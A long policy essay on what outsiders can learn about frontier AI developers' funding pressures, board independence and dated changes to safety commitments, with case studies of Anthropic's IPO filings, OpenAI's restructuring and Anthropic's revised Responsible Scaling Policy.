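Amazon has little formal power over Anthropic, with no vote, board seat or right to send an observer to board meetings, but it has a lot of money at stake. The notes it bought in 2023 and 2024 convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), while the public paid $83 a share. Amazon therefore has reason to want fast growth, but also to fear a disaster that would wipe out its gains. Nothing in the published terms shows that Amazon has asked Anthropic to change a safety rule.

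The size of Amazon's stake in Anthropic depends on which shares are counted. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts it at 14.7% after the listing, or 23.8% if Amazon converted all its notes. Yet Amazon's agreement caps its stake at 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive the cap. The cap may be based on a total that includes shares employees and others could still claim. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth $1.1 trillion without those shares and $1.5 trillion with them, so Amazon's 14.7% would be about 10.8% of the larger total. A disclosure rule should specify whether to include those shares.

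### Conditions, loans and fixed costs

Google's agreement has the term that bears most clearly on safety. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue. A developer with such a target might lose expected funding if it delayed a model. Anthropic redacted the target, so the public cannot tell how close the company is to meeting it.

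The condition probably has little force now, and outsiders learned about it only after Anthropic had enough money to ignore it. About $20 billion of the funding remained in October, and Google's $10 billion purchase of shares alongside the listing should have reduced that to $10 billion. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it raised about $79 billion more from the public. A condition on $30 billion would have mattered far more to a company with only $20.28 billion, which is what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

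Suppliers can also be lenders. Rijo describes an agreement under which Broadcom, a chip company, accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash as rent for equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of notes would grow in five years to about $1.56 billion at 9%, or about $1.90 billion at 13%. An outsider would want to know what counts as a breach, because a lender that can raise the interest rate has some influence over the borrower.

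Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The first-year payments average $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Its savings could cover the whole first year, so it should be able to afford to delay a model release by a few months. Over a longer period it needs much higher revenue, which gives it a reason to keep releasing better models even if no supplier or investor asks it to.

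Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Muppidi and Hirsch note that one SpaceX deal allows cancellation from 2027 with 90 days' notice. A mandate should therefore require developers to disclose the cost of leaving each large contract as well as its full value.

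### Who controls Anthropic's votes

Anthropic has separated ownership from control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one jointly owned company | 50.1% of votes on ordinary matters |
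| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

Public shareholders and Amazon therefore can't force the founders to release a model. This protects the company against one kind of commercial pressure but makes the founders' own finances more important. Rijo reports that Amodei also controls the votes of two charities' shares, through proxies the charities cannot revoke. A list of owners would not show this unless it included their voting agreements.

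Employees also gain or lose with the share price. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most other holders must wait up to 180 days. National Law Review counts about 23 dates or events that could release more shares for sale. Outsiders could compare these dates with those of model releases, although some will match by chance if a company releases models often.

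### What is public about the other developers

OpenAI is still private. In June it sent the SEC a confidential draft registration statement, but it has since pushed the listing to 2027. A confidential filing lets a company prepare to list without publishing its accounts, as The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* explains, so OpenAI's revenue figures come from its own statements and press reports. In March it claimed revenue of $2 billion a month, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided*, but outsiders had no audited accounts to compare with that figure.

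Some of OpenAI's owners and suppliers are known from announcements. Microsoft has invested $13 billion since 2019. In October 2025 the two companies said that Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI has raised a lot of money since then, so Microsoft's share has probably changed. OpenAI's investors also include Amazon and the chip company Nvidia, so Amazon has backed both leading standalone developers. The public does not know how much of OpenAI's revenue comes from its investors or what conditions they attached to their money.

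SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and listed its own shares in June. As a listed company it must publish accounts, but they also cover rockets and satellite internet. Anthropic's filing shows that Anthropic, a competitor, expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which outsiders would otherwise have had trouble learning. SpaceXAI can therefore make money from Claude's success as well as from its own Grok models. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, SpaceX has also arranged to lease $40 billion of AI equipment from the investment firm Apollo (unrelated to Apollo Research).

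Google's and Meta's audited accounts contain less information about AI than Anthropic's do, although both companies have published them for years. Large groups report results for the divisions their managers use to run the business. Google's parent, Alphabet, includes sales of AI models in its cloud division, along with storage and other services, and reports part of the cost of developing the models at group level. Meta has divided its results between its apps and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. A reader can't work out from these results what Google's Gemini models earn or who their largest customers are.

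The gap may matter less for Alphabet and Meta because both make most of their money from advertising, so one buyer of AI models probably has little power over them. Their ownership is also well documented. Alphabet's founders hold just over half of its votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds around 60% of Meta's. The omission of defence contracts is more serious, because a contract too small to mention in either group's accounts could still give the company a reason to change what it allows its models to do.

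### Would stock market listings close the gap?

Anthropic disclosed a great deal of information when it listed its shares. The prospectus ran to 335 pages, with 33 attached documents. The company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares can be liable for false statements in the prospectus. Anthropic must now also publish accounts every quarter.

The information came late, however. According to National Law Review, Anthropic left the table of its contractual obligations blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the first public version. It filled in the table on 2 November, 17 days before trading began. The terms on which Amazon's notes convert into shares appeared only two days before trading. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that companies can keep drafts confidential until 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors. This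 timetable suits people deciding whether to buy shares, but it would not help anyone judge a model the company had released six months earlier.

Developers also decide whether to list their shares. OpenAI said in June that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). A mandate that relied on securities law would cover a developer only once it sought money from public investors.

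The main difficulty is that securities law protects investors, so its test for disclosure is whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. Investors in a company worth more than $1 trillion may not care about a $50 million contract, but the public might care a lot if the contract exempted a police force from a usage rule. The same test determines what companies can redact. Anthropic withheld Google's revenue targets under a rule that covers only terms a company considers immaterial to investors, but anyone testing whether money affects release dates would want to see those targets first.

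Defenders of securities law can reply that safety matters to investors too, because a dangerous model could bring lawsuits, bans and lost customers. Of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, 94 describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing also revealed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. An outsider judging whether the company resists commercial pressure would want facts like this.

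However, the prospectus warns that using AI to speed up research could make models advance faster than the safety work needed to control them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads it as also telling investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without this kind of self-improvement. He thinks the document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Whether or not he is right, the prospectus gave investors a fairly direct account of a conflict between growth and caution.

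Still, general warnings are little help in identifying who is applying pressure. Companies list almost everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Investors also bear only part of the harm, because they can lose no more than the value of their shares, just as an insurer can lose no more than a policy's maximum payout.

Securities law may do more good through its ban on misleading statements. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main anti-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. Investors might be able to sue a listed developer that told them it applied its usage rules to everyone while secretly exempting a large customer. A developer that never described its usage rules to investors would be harder to challenge. Without a separate duty to disclose exceptions, developers could reduce their legal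 risk by saying less.

The SEC could help without a new statute by explaining how its existing rules apply to AI safety commitments, as it did for climate risk in 2010. Its staff can already ask a company for the redacted parts of a contract, but they would read them to decide whether investors needed the information. No state AI law requires a developer to give those parts to a safety regulator.

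## Developers' boards

Pressure from customers, investors and suppliers mostly reaches a developer through its executives. The directors can resist it, because they appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them. Whether they would really hold back a profitable model depends on three things, and outsiders need different evidence for each:

- whether directors have ties that give them a reason to side with management;
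- whether they have the legal power to stop a release;
- whether they hear about problems from anyone except management.

A board can be independent and still lack the authority or information it needs. A retired judge who owns no technology shares might sit on a committee that can only give advice. Even a committee with a veto is little use if executives never tell it that a test went badly.

### How stock exchanges test independence

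The best-known tests of directors' ties come from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq. Both normally require a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent. On the NYSE, the board must decide that a director has no material relationship with the company. On Nasdaq, it must decide that no relationship would interfere with the director's independent judgement. Some ties disqualify a director whatever the board thinks:

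| Tie | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The director worked for the company in the last three years, or a close relative was an executive there | Much the same |
| Pay | The director or a close relative received over $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the last three years, apart from directors' fees | Much the same |
| Business dealings | The director works for a firm, or a close relative is an executive of one, whose payments to or from the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater | The director or a close relative is a partner, executive or controlling shareholder of a firm whose payments to or from the company exceeded $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater |

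Neither exchange disqualifies a director just for owning the company's shares, even a large stake, because the tests measure independence from management. That makes sense for protecting investors, since a large shareholder has good reason to watch the executives closely, but less sense for safety, since such a shareholder may want a model released even more than the executives do.

Audit committee members face a stricter federal test. They may not accept any consulting or advisory fee from the company, however small, and they may not be its affiliates, which broadly means people who control it.

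A company is a "controlled company" if one person, group or firm holds more than half the votes for directors. Controlled companies must have an independent audit committee, but they do not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent pay and nominating committees. This exemption therefore applies to the companies where directors probably find it hardest to oppose whoever is in charge.

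Suppose a retired software executive joins a developer's board while owning $40 million of shares in a chip company, a 0.1% stake. The developer accounts for 15% of the chip company's sales. She passes the NYSE's business test because she doesn't work for the chip company, and Nasdaq's because she doesn't control it. She could even join the audit committee, since she takes no fees from the developer. The SEC's rules on related-party transactions don't cover her stake because it is below 10%. Her fellow directors could still decide that the stake was too large, but no fixed rule would require them to.

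Suppose an evaluator recommends a pause that would halve the developer's chip purchases for a year, reducing the chip company's sales by 7.5%. If its share price fell by the same proportion, she would lose $3 million, or ten years' pay for a director who earns $300,000 a year. She might vote for the pause anyway, but outsiders would want to know about the shares.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and one of its directors, was an early investor in the chip company Cerebras. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing power from Cerebras. Altman could not count as an independent director even without this investment, because he is an executive.

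### OpenAI's board in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board looked fairly independent. Three of its six members, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, worked elsewhere and held no shares in OpenAI. The board had clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November those three members and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to remove Altman, and the board announced that he had not been consistently candid with it.

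Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors could keep legal control of the company, but it would have almost no staff. Altman returned after five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

To predict this, an outsider would have needed to know how much employees stood to lose and how easily Microsoft could hire them, which a list of the directors' own ties would not have shown. The board had also been short of information. Toner later said that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had found that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal. Readers could not judge that finding because OpenAI published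 only a summary of the firm's review.

### OpenAI's two boards today

Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change if OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum setting out California's terms.

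On paper, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The memorandum gives the foundation the "sole" power to appoint those directors. It also gives the foundation the power to remove them, but without the word "sole", so shareholders might also have some right to remove them. The company's certificate of incorporation should show whether they do.

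The main weakness is that the two boards overlap. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but most of the foundation's other directors may. The first chair under the new structure, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, seems to have been the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two such directors, including the chair, within a year. That deadline fell in late October 2026, and anyone can check whether it was met by comparing the two membership lists. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, some of it from the company's own chief compliance officer.

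In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The failed dismissal of Altman is arguably evidence that it once tried. Weissman's criticism would be much easier to test if the committee publicly disclosed each time it changed or stopped a release.

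The California memorandum also requires most of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. This test is wider than either stock exchange's and might well exclude the director with the chip shares. But the company's board decides who passes, and the memorandum does not require it to publish its reasons.

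Kolter has broad rights to information, but their usefulness depends partly on management. As chair, he can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the directors regularly receive, along with any additional safety information they get. Executives normally prepare this information, so he could be as badly informed as the directors. Transluce's pilot is better in this respect because the committee receives the evaluator's complete report.

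California also gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to change control or give up its sole right to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto either step.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, a trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. The trust is meant to have five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and the trustees elect their successors. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board in 2026, according to Anthropic.

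The other three seats belong to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, an early investor. The founders' jointly owned company has the deciding vote on these seats, and any four of the seven founders can direct that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If all three backed management, the trust's four directors would all have to vote together to overrule it. If one of the four were recused, the board would be tied three to three.

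The trust's power is also indirect. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, it can elect and remove its directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive. To stop a release against management's wishes, the trustees would have to:

1. learn about the problem;
2. persuade their directors to act, or replace them;
3. rely on those directors to outvote the rest of the board.

This could take weeks, and customers might already be using the model by then. The trust is better suited to changing the company's general direction than to stopping one release.

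Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its public purpose, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). They must therefore consider shareholders' finances even when they deal with safety, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore those finances. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over how Anthropic's directors balance these interests, so someone harmed by a model could not.

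Shareholders may also be able to change the trust itself. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to amend it:

- The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow over time.

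The forum calls the last of these a "failsafe" against the trustees. After reading the 2026 prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes are almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged to charity.

It is reasonable to want some way to overrule the five trustees, since the public did not elect them and they might turn out to be incompetent. But the founders and employees generally gain when the company grows, so they are also the people the trustees might need to restrain. A disclosure should state the exact vote needed to change the trust and how many of those votes management and staff already hold.

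Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust presumably chose both, as neither is a founder or an investor's representative. If one of them had a conflict, a single person would be left to decide. Financial Express reports that the audit and compensation committees are fully independent. The nominating committee is not, because the trust's voting power makes Anthropic a controlled company, and Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

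Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested". That leaves open whether they own shares in Amazon, Google or Nvidia, whose revenue depends partly on how fast Anthropic grows. A disclosure rule should therefore require the same information from trustees as from directors.

### Meta, Google and xAI

At the other large developers, the people in charge can usually replace any director who opposes them. Meta's directors could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive, but as controlling shareholder he could then vote to replace them. A true report that most of the board is independent would therefore reveal little about who would win a disagreement.

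A regulator can limit this kind of control, as the Federal Trade Commission did in its 2019 settlement with Facebook (now Meta). The company agreed to create a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee chose the members, and Zuckerberg could not remove them on his own. An outside assessor reported directly to the committee every quarter. A safety committee could work the same way, though Meta accepted these terms only after a long investigation and with a $5 billion penalty.

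Google DeepMind, which develops Google's models, is part of Alphabet, whose board is responsible for the whole group. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure and that Google had rejected the idea. Alphabet's founders can outvote all other shareholders, so even a determined board would need their support.

xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. xAI began as a benefit corporation but gave up that status by May 2024. Most people learned this only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from Nevada's company records. The records were public all along, but outsiders had to know to look for them.

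### Which governing documents are public

Listed companies must file their certificates of incorporation and bylaws with the SEC, so anyone can read those of Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic. They must also state whether the charters of their audit, compensation and nominating committees are on their websites, but the rule does not mention safety committees.

OpenAI is private, but Delaware sells copies of certificates of incorporation to anyone, and California has published its memorandum. The memorandum bases the safety committee's authority on a board resolution of 15 September 2024 but quotes only part of it. It also requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety. OpenAI must send the contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish it. Outsiders therefore know that the committee can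 halt a release, but not what procedure it must follow.

Until Anthropic's listing, outsiders relied mostly on summaries of how its trust worked. A mandate should require the full text of any agreement that determines who appoints or removes a majority of directors, because a summary can omit an important exception.

### How information reaches directors

Directors often depend on the executives they oversee for information about the company. One remedy is internal audit, a team of employees who check whether the company's controls work and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. The NYSE requires listed companies to have such a team, but Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic list their shares, does not.

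Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide auditing into three levels: a model's behaviour, the systems around it (such as access controls), and the company's governance (including who can override a safety decision). They expect governance audits to be the cheapest and to stay accurate longest, because decision-making rules change less often than models do. They found little evidence at the time that outside checks on developers covered governance.

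An internal auditor could choose ten past releases and compare what evaluators wrote with what the directors received. If an evaluator called a safeguard "easy to bypass" and the board's papers called it "an area for continued improvement", the auditor would have found that the evaluator's finding was softened before it reached the directors. Outsiders would need both documents to make this comparison.

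Internal auditors are still employees, and many would own shares in the company. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists, which would add expertise and some distance from management. A formal reporting line to the board may not protect the head of audit much if the chief executive hires, pays and dismisses them.

Outside auditors can also avoid the filter by reporting directly to the board. Brundage and colleagues propose giving boards the full reports even when the public sees redacted ones. The European code of practice requires someone at board level to be responsible for assurance about serious risks. The White House accord calls for an independent board committee, but The National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious finding.

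### What to publish

To test a board's independence on safety, outsiders would need:

- each director's and trustee's financial interests in the developer, its rivals, and its main suppliers, customers and investors, including those of spouses and dependent children;
- who appointed each director, who can remove them, and when their term ends;
- the charter of every committee that deals with safety, including whether it can block a release or only advise;
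- each recusal, with its general subject and the number of members left to decide;
- each member's attendance at safety committee meetings;
- how often the committee met internal auditors and outside evaluators without managers present, and whether it received their full reports;
- every decision in which the committee blocked, delayed or set conditions on a release, and every time someone overruled it.

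Developers could disclose directors' shareholdings in bands, such as $1 million to $5 million, as members of Congress do in their financial disclosures. Readers need to know whether a director has $10,000 or $10 million at stake, but they rarely need the exact figure.

Attendance would be easy to add to a disclosure mandate, since the SEC already requires listed companies to name any director who attended fewer than 75% of the meetings they were expected to attend. That figure combines board and committee meetings, so a director could miss every safety discussion and still stay above the threshold.

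The last item is probably the most useful because it covers how the committee used its power. A delay is much better evidence of independence if management wanted to release the model on time than if the executives had already decided to wait and the committee only agreed with them.

### Would directors speak less freely?

Directors might object that they need privacy to disagree. A director who expects to see their doubts in the press may keep quiet, or raise them in a phone call that leaves no record. Directors also have a reason to write less down because lawyers could later use a frank warning against the company.

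The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that this is a real risk. After it began publishing transcripts of its interest-rate meetings in the 1990s, newer members brought more data to the meetings but also became more willing to follow the chairman's lead. However, the Federal Reserve waits about five years to publish the transcripts, but announces the decision and each member's vote on the day of the meeting.

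A safety committee could likewise publish its decisions without its minutes, so that readers would not learn who said what. An entry might read: "On 4 May we delayed Model X by 20 days for more tests of its cyber safeguards. Management had proposed releasing it on schedule. We had received both evaluators' full reports. One of our four members recused himself because he owned shares in a supplier." If an entry might help an attacker, the committee could send it to a regulator first, as with an evaluator's redactions.

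Executives could avoid a recorded rejection by withdrawing a proposal they expected the committee to reject. A committee that reported no blocked releases might approve everything, or it might be so strict that managers never brought it a model that wasn't ready. The record would be easier to interpret if it also included how many releases the committee had reviewed and how many of those management had changed or withdrawn after the committee's first questions.

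## Dated records of changes to safety commitments

A safety committee reviews releases against the developer's own rules, which the developer can rewrite. Suppose a safety framework requires every model to pass an outside test before release. A model fails, the developer drops the requirement, and the committee truthfully reports that the release complied with the framework. To judge that report, outsiders need to know when the rule changed, who changed it and why.

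A change record is a dated list of every change to a developer's constraints, which are its public commitments limiting what it will build, release or allow. They appear in safety frameworks, usage policies (the rules for customers) and company charters. Like the edit history of a clinical trial's registry entry, a change record preserves what the developer promised before it knew how its models would perform.

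### The fields and what they reveal

| Field | What it lets a reader detect |
|---|---|
| Old and new text, in full | Changes that the developer's own summary leaves out |
| Date proposed | Whether work on the change began before the event that supposedly prompted it |
| Date approved | Whether the developer made the decision before a launch or contract, even if it published the change afterwards |
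| Date of effect | Which version of the rule applied to a given model |
| Date published | How long the public was relying on an outdated rule |
| Approver | Whether executives relaxed a rule that only the board should change |
| Dissent | Whether anyone with a vote opposed the change |
| Stated reason | Whether the explanation fits the evidence, and whether it later changes |
| Models affected | Whether the change let a particular model through |
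| Waivers | Whether the developer excused a model or customer from a rule without editing it |

A reader who sees only one of the four dates can misjudge which models a change affected. Suppose executives propose on 2 March to halve the time that outside evaluators get with each new model. The board approves the change on 20 March, it takes effect the next day, and the company launches a model on 28 March. On 18 April the company publishes the new rule and its reasons. A reader who saw only the publication date would think the change came three weeks after the launch, when it had already shortened the tests of that model.

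Waivers need their own field because they create exceptions to a policy without changing its text. In June 2024, Anthropic said it might relax some of its usage restrictions in contracts with selected government agencies, for example to allow lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept other restrictions, including those on weapons and domestic surveillance. Readers knew that exceptions could exist, but they could not learn from the usage policy alone which agencies had one.

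Anthropic already keeps a partial change record for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the old text of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as its outside testers. Anthropic set this goal on 19 February 2026 with a target of 1 January 2027, completed it on 6 October, and on 19 October removed it from the current list and explained how it had met it. Readers can see that Anthropic removed the goal because, by its own account, it had finished the work, and not because it had given up.

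### The 30-day rule

California, New York and Illinois require a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer in the example above would have complied two days before the deadline.

The rule is still better than none, because it forces the developer to commit to a reason that outsiders can compare with later evidence. In Illinois, a misleading reason might also break the ban on materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

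The proposed FRONTIER Act has stronger penalties but leaves gaps. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives allows a fine of up to $1 million for each day that a developer fails to publish its justification for changing its framework. The justification is due within 30 days, but the bill sets no clear deadline for publishing the revised framework. The bill's ban on false statements covers reports about individual models, so a false justification might not violate it.

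Neither California nor Illinois defines a material change. The FRONTIER Act uses the term "significant change" and would give regulators 180 days to write the criteria. Until then, a developer would mostly decide for itself which changes count.

Anthropic's revision of April 2026 shows how uncertain that judgement can be. On its policy page, Anthropic said that neither of the two main updates significantly changed the policy's substance. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the same revision as mostly clarification, but one of the updates as involving "some substantive changes". Anthropic published the revision anyway, but a less open company could have used the first description to justify not publishing it.

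Waivers may also fall outside the rule, because they do not change the framework's text. The FRONTIER Act's definition is slightly wider, since it includes significant changes in how a developer manages risk under its framework. That bill and the Illinois General Assembly's text would also require the annual auditor to describe material deviations and the reasons for them. This should reveal some waivers, though up to a year late. But the auditor would not have to describe exceptions that the framework lets the chief executive make, because those are not deviations.

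The biggest gap may be that the rule covers only one kind of document. Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its best-known safety framework, that it addresses laws such as SB 53 through separate compliance documents. It is therefore unclear whether California's rule applied when Anthropic removed a central commitment from that policy in February 2026. The rule probably does not cover usage policies unless a developer has made them part of its framework.

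Some developers announce new commitments in blog posts. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports on one in which Amodei said that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards a model must meet before training begins. He said that no incident had prompted the change, which delayed the company's next model by at least six weeks. Unless the old and new standards are both on record, outsiders could not tell if the company quietly lowered its standards next year.

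### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that commitment with weaker ones that depend on competitors.

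The current wording covers two main situations in which Anthropic would delay a highly capable model:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

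Neither applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but does not promise to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing its policy. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build, and it cited a RAND report that called the highest security standard "currently not possible". The new policy adds that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

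Only some of these reasons support dropping the pause. Uncertainty about a threshold could equally be a reason to pause earlier, and Anthropic says it applied safeguards as a precaution in such cases. The argument about competitors is more relevant, but it depends on a forecast of their behavior. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME that he understood the change but thought it a bad sign for society's readiness. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He conceded that it had been easy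 to think the promise was binding.

Anthropic explained the reason for this decision well, but it has not published everything a change record would need. The old and new texts are public, but Anthropic's policy page has a redline (a copy with the edits marked) for only four of the seven revisions up to May 2026. The three without one include the rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026, where readers would need it most. Under the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In its announcement, Anthropic did not give the dates of the proposal or the vote, or say whether any director or trustee objected.

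### One threshold, redefined twice

The new policy also shows how a constraint can change through its definitions. One threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which version 3.0 defined as compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. That is harder to reach, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

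On 8 July Anthropic revised the threshold again, explaining that constant or slowing progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This is a reasonable way to define the accelerating loop Anthropic wants to detect, but it excludes a case that some readers might have counted.

Anthropic's August risk report assessed the company's models as of 15 July, a week later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by METR's calculation the private version of Anthropic's report implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned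 towards the view that the models had not crossed it. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence from the following months differently and thought that Anthropic had now crossed the threshold.

Small changes in a definition matter when a result is this close. The July entry in a change record should have shown whether any existing model would have fallen on the other side of the threshold under the April wording. The public cannot work this out because Anthropic redacted some of the underlying figures.

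Anthropic then changed its conclusion within days. Zinner compared three versions of a paragraph in the company's stock market filings. In the 26 October version, Anthropic stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In the 2 November version, it said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. By 10 November, it had decided that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone reading only the policy would have missed this decision, so a change record should also include decisions about whether a threshold has been met.

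### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Under the new version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through other rules, including its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI promised to publicly disclose any such adjustment.

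OpenAI explained that the framework should concentrate on a few severe and measurable risks. It published a list of the changes, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, compared the old and new texts and pointed out that the list omitted one. The framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. OpenAI also did not say in the announcement when it had made the decision or whether anyone had opposed it.

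If a developer moves its commitments on a risk to another document, the 30-day rule may not cover later changes to them. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The reorganisation may have improved the document, but if a future edit weakened its rules on manipulation, the state laws would probably not require OpenAI to justify the change.

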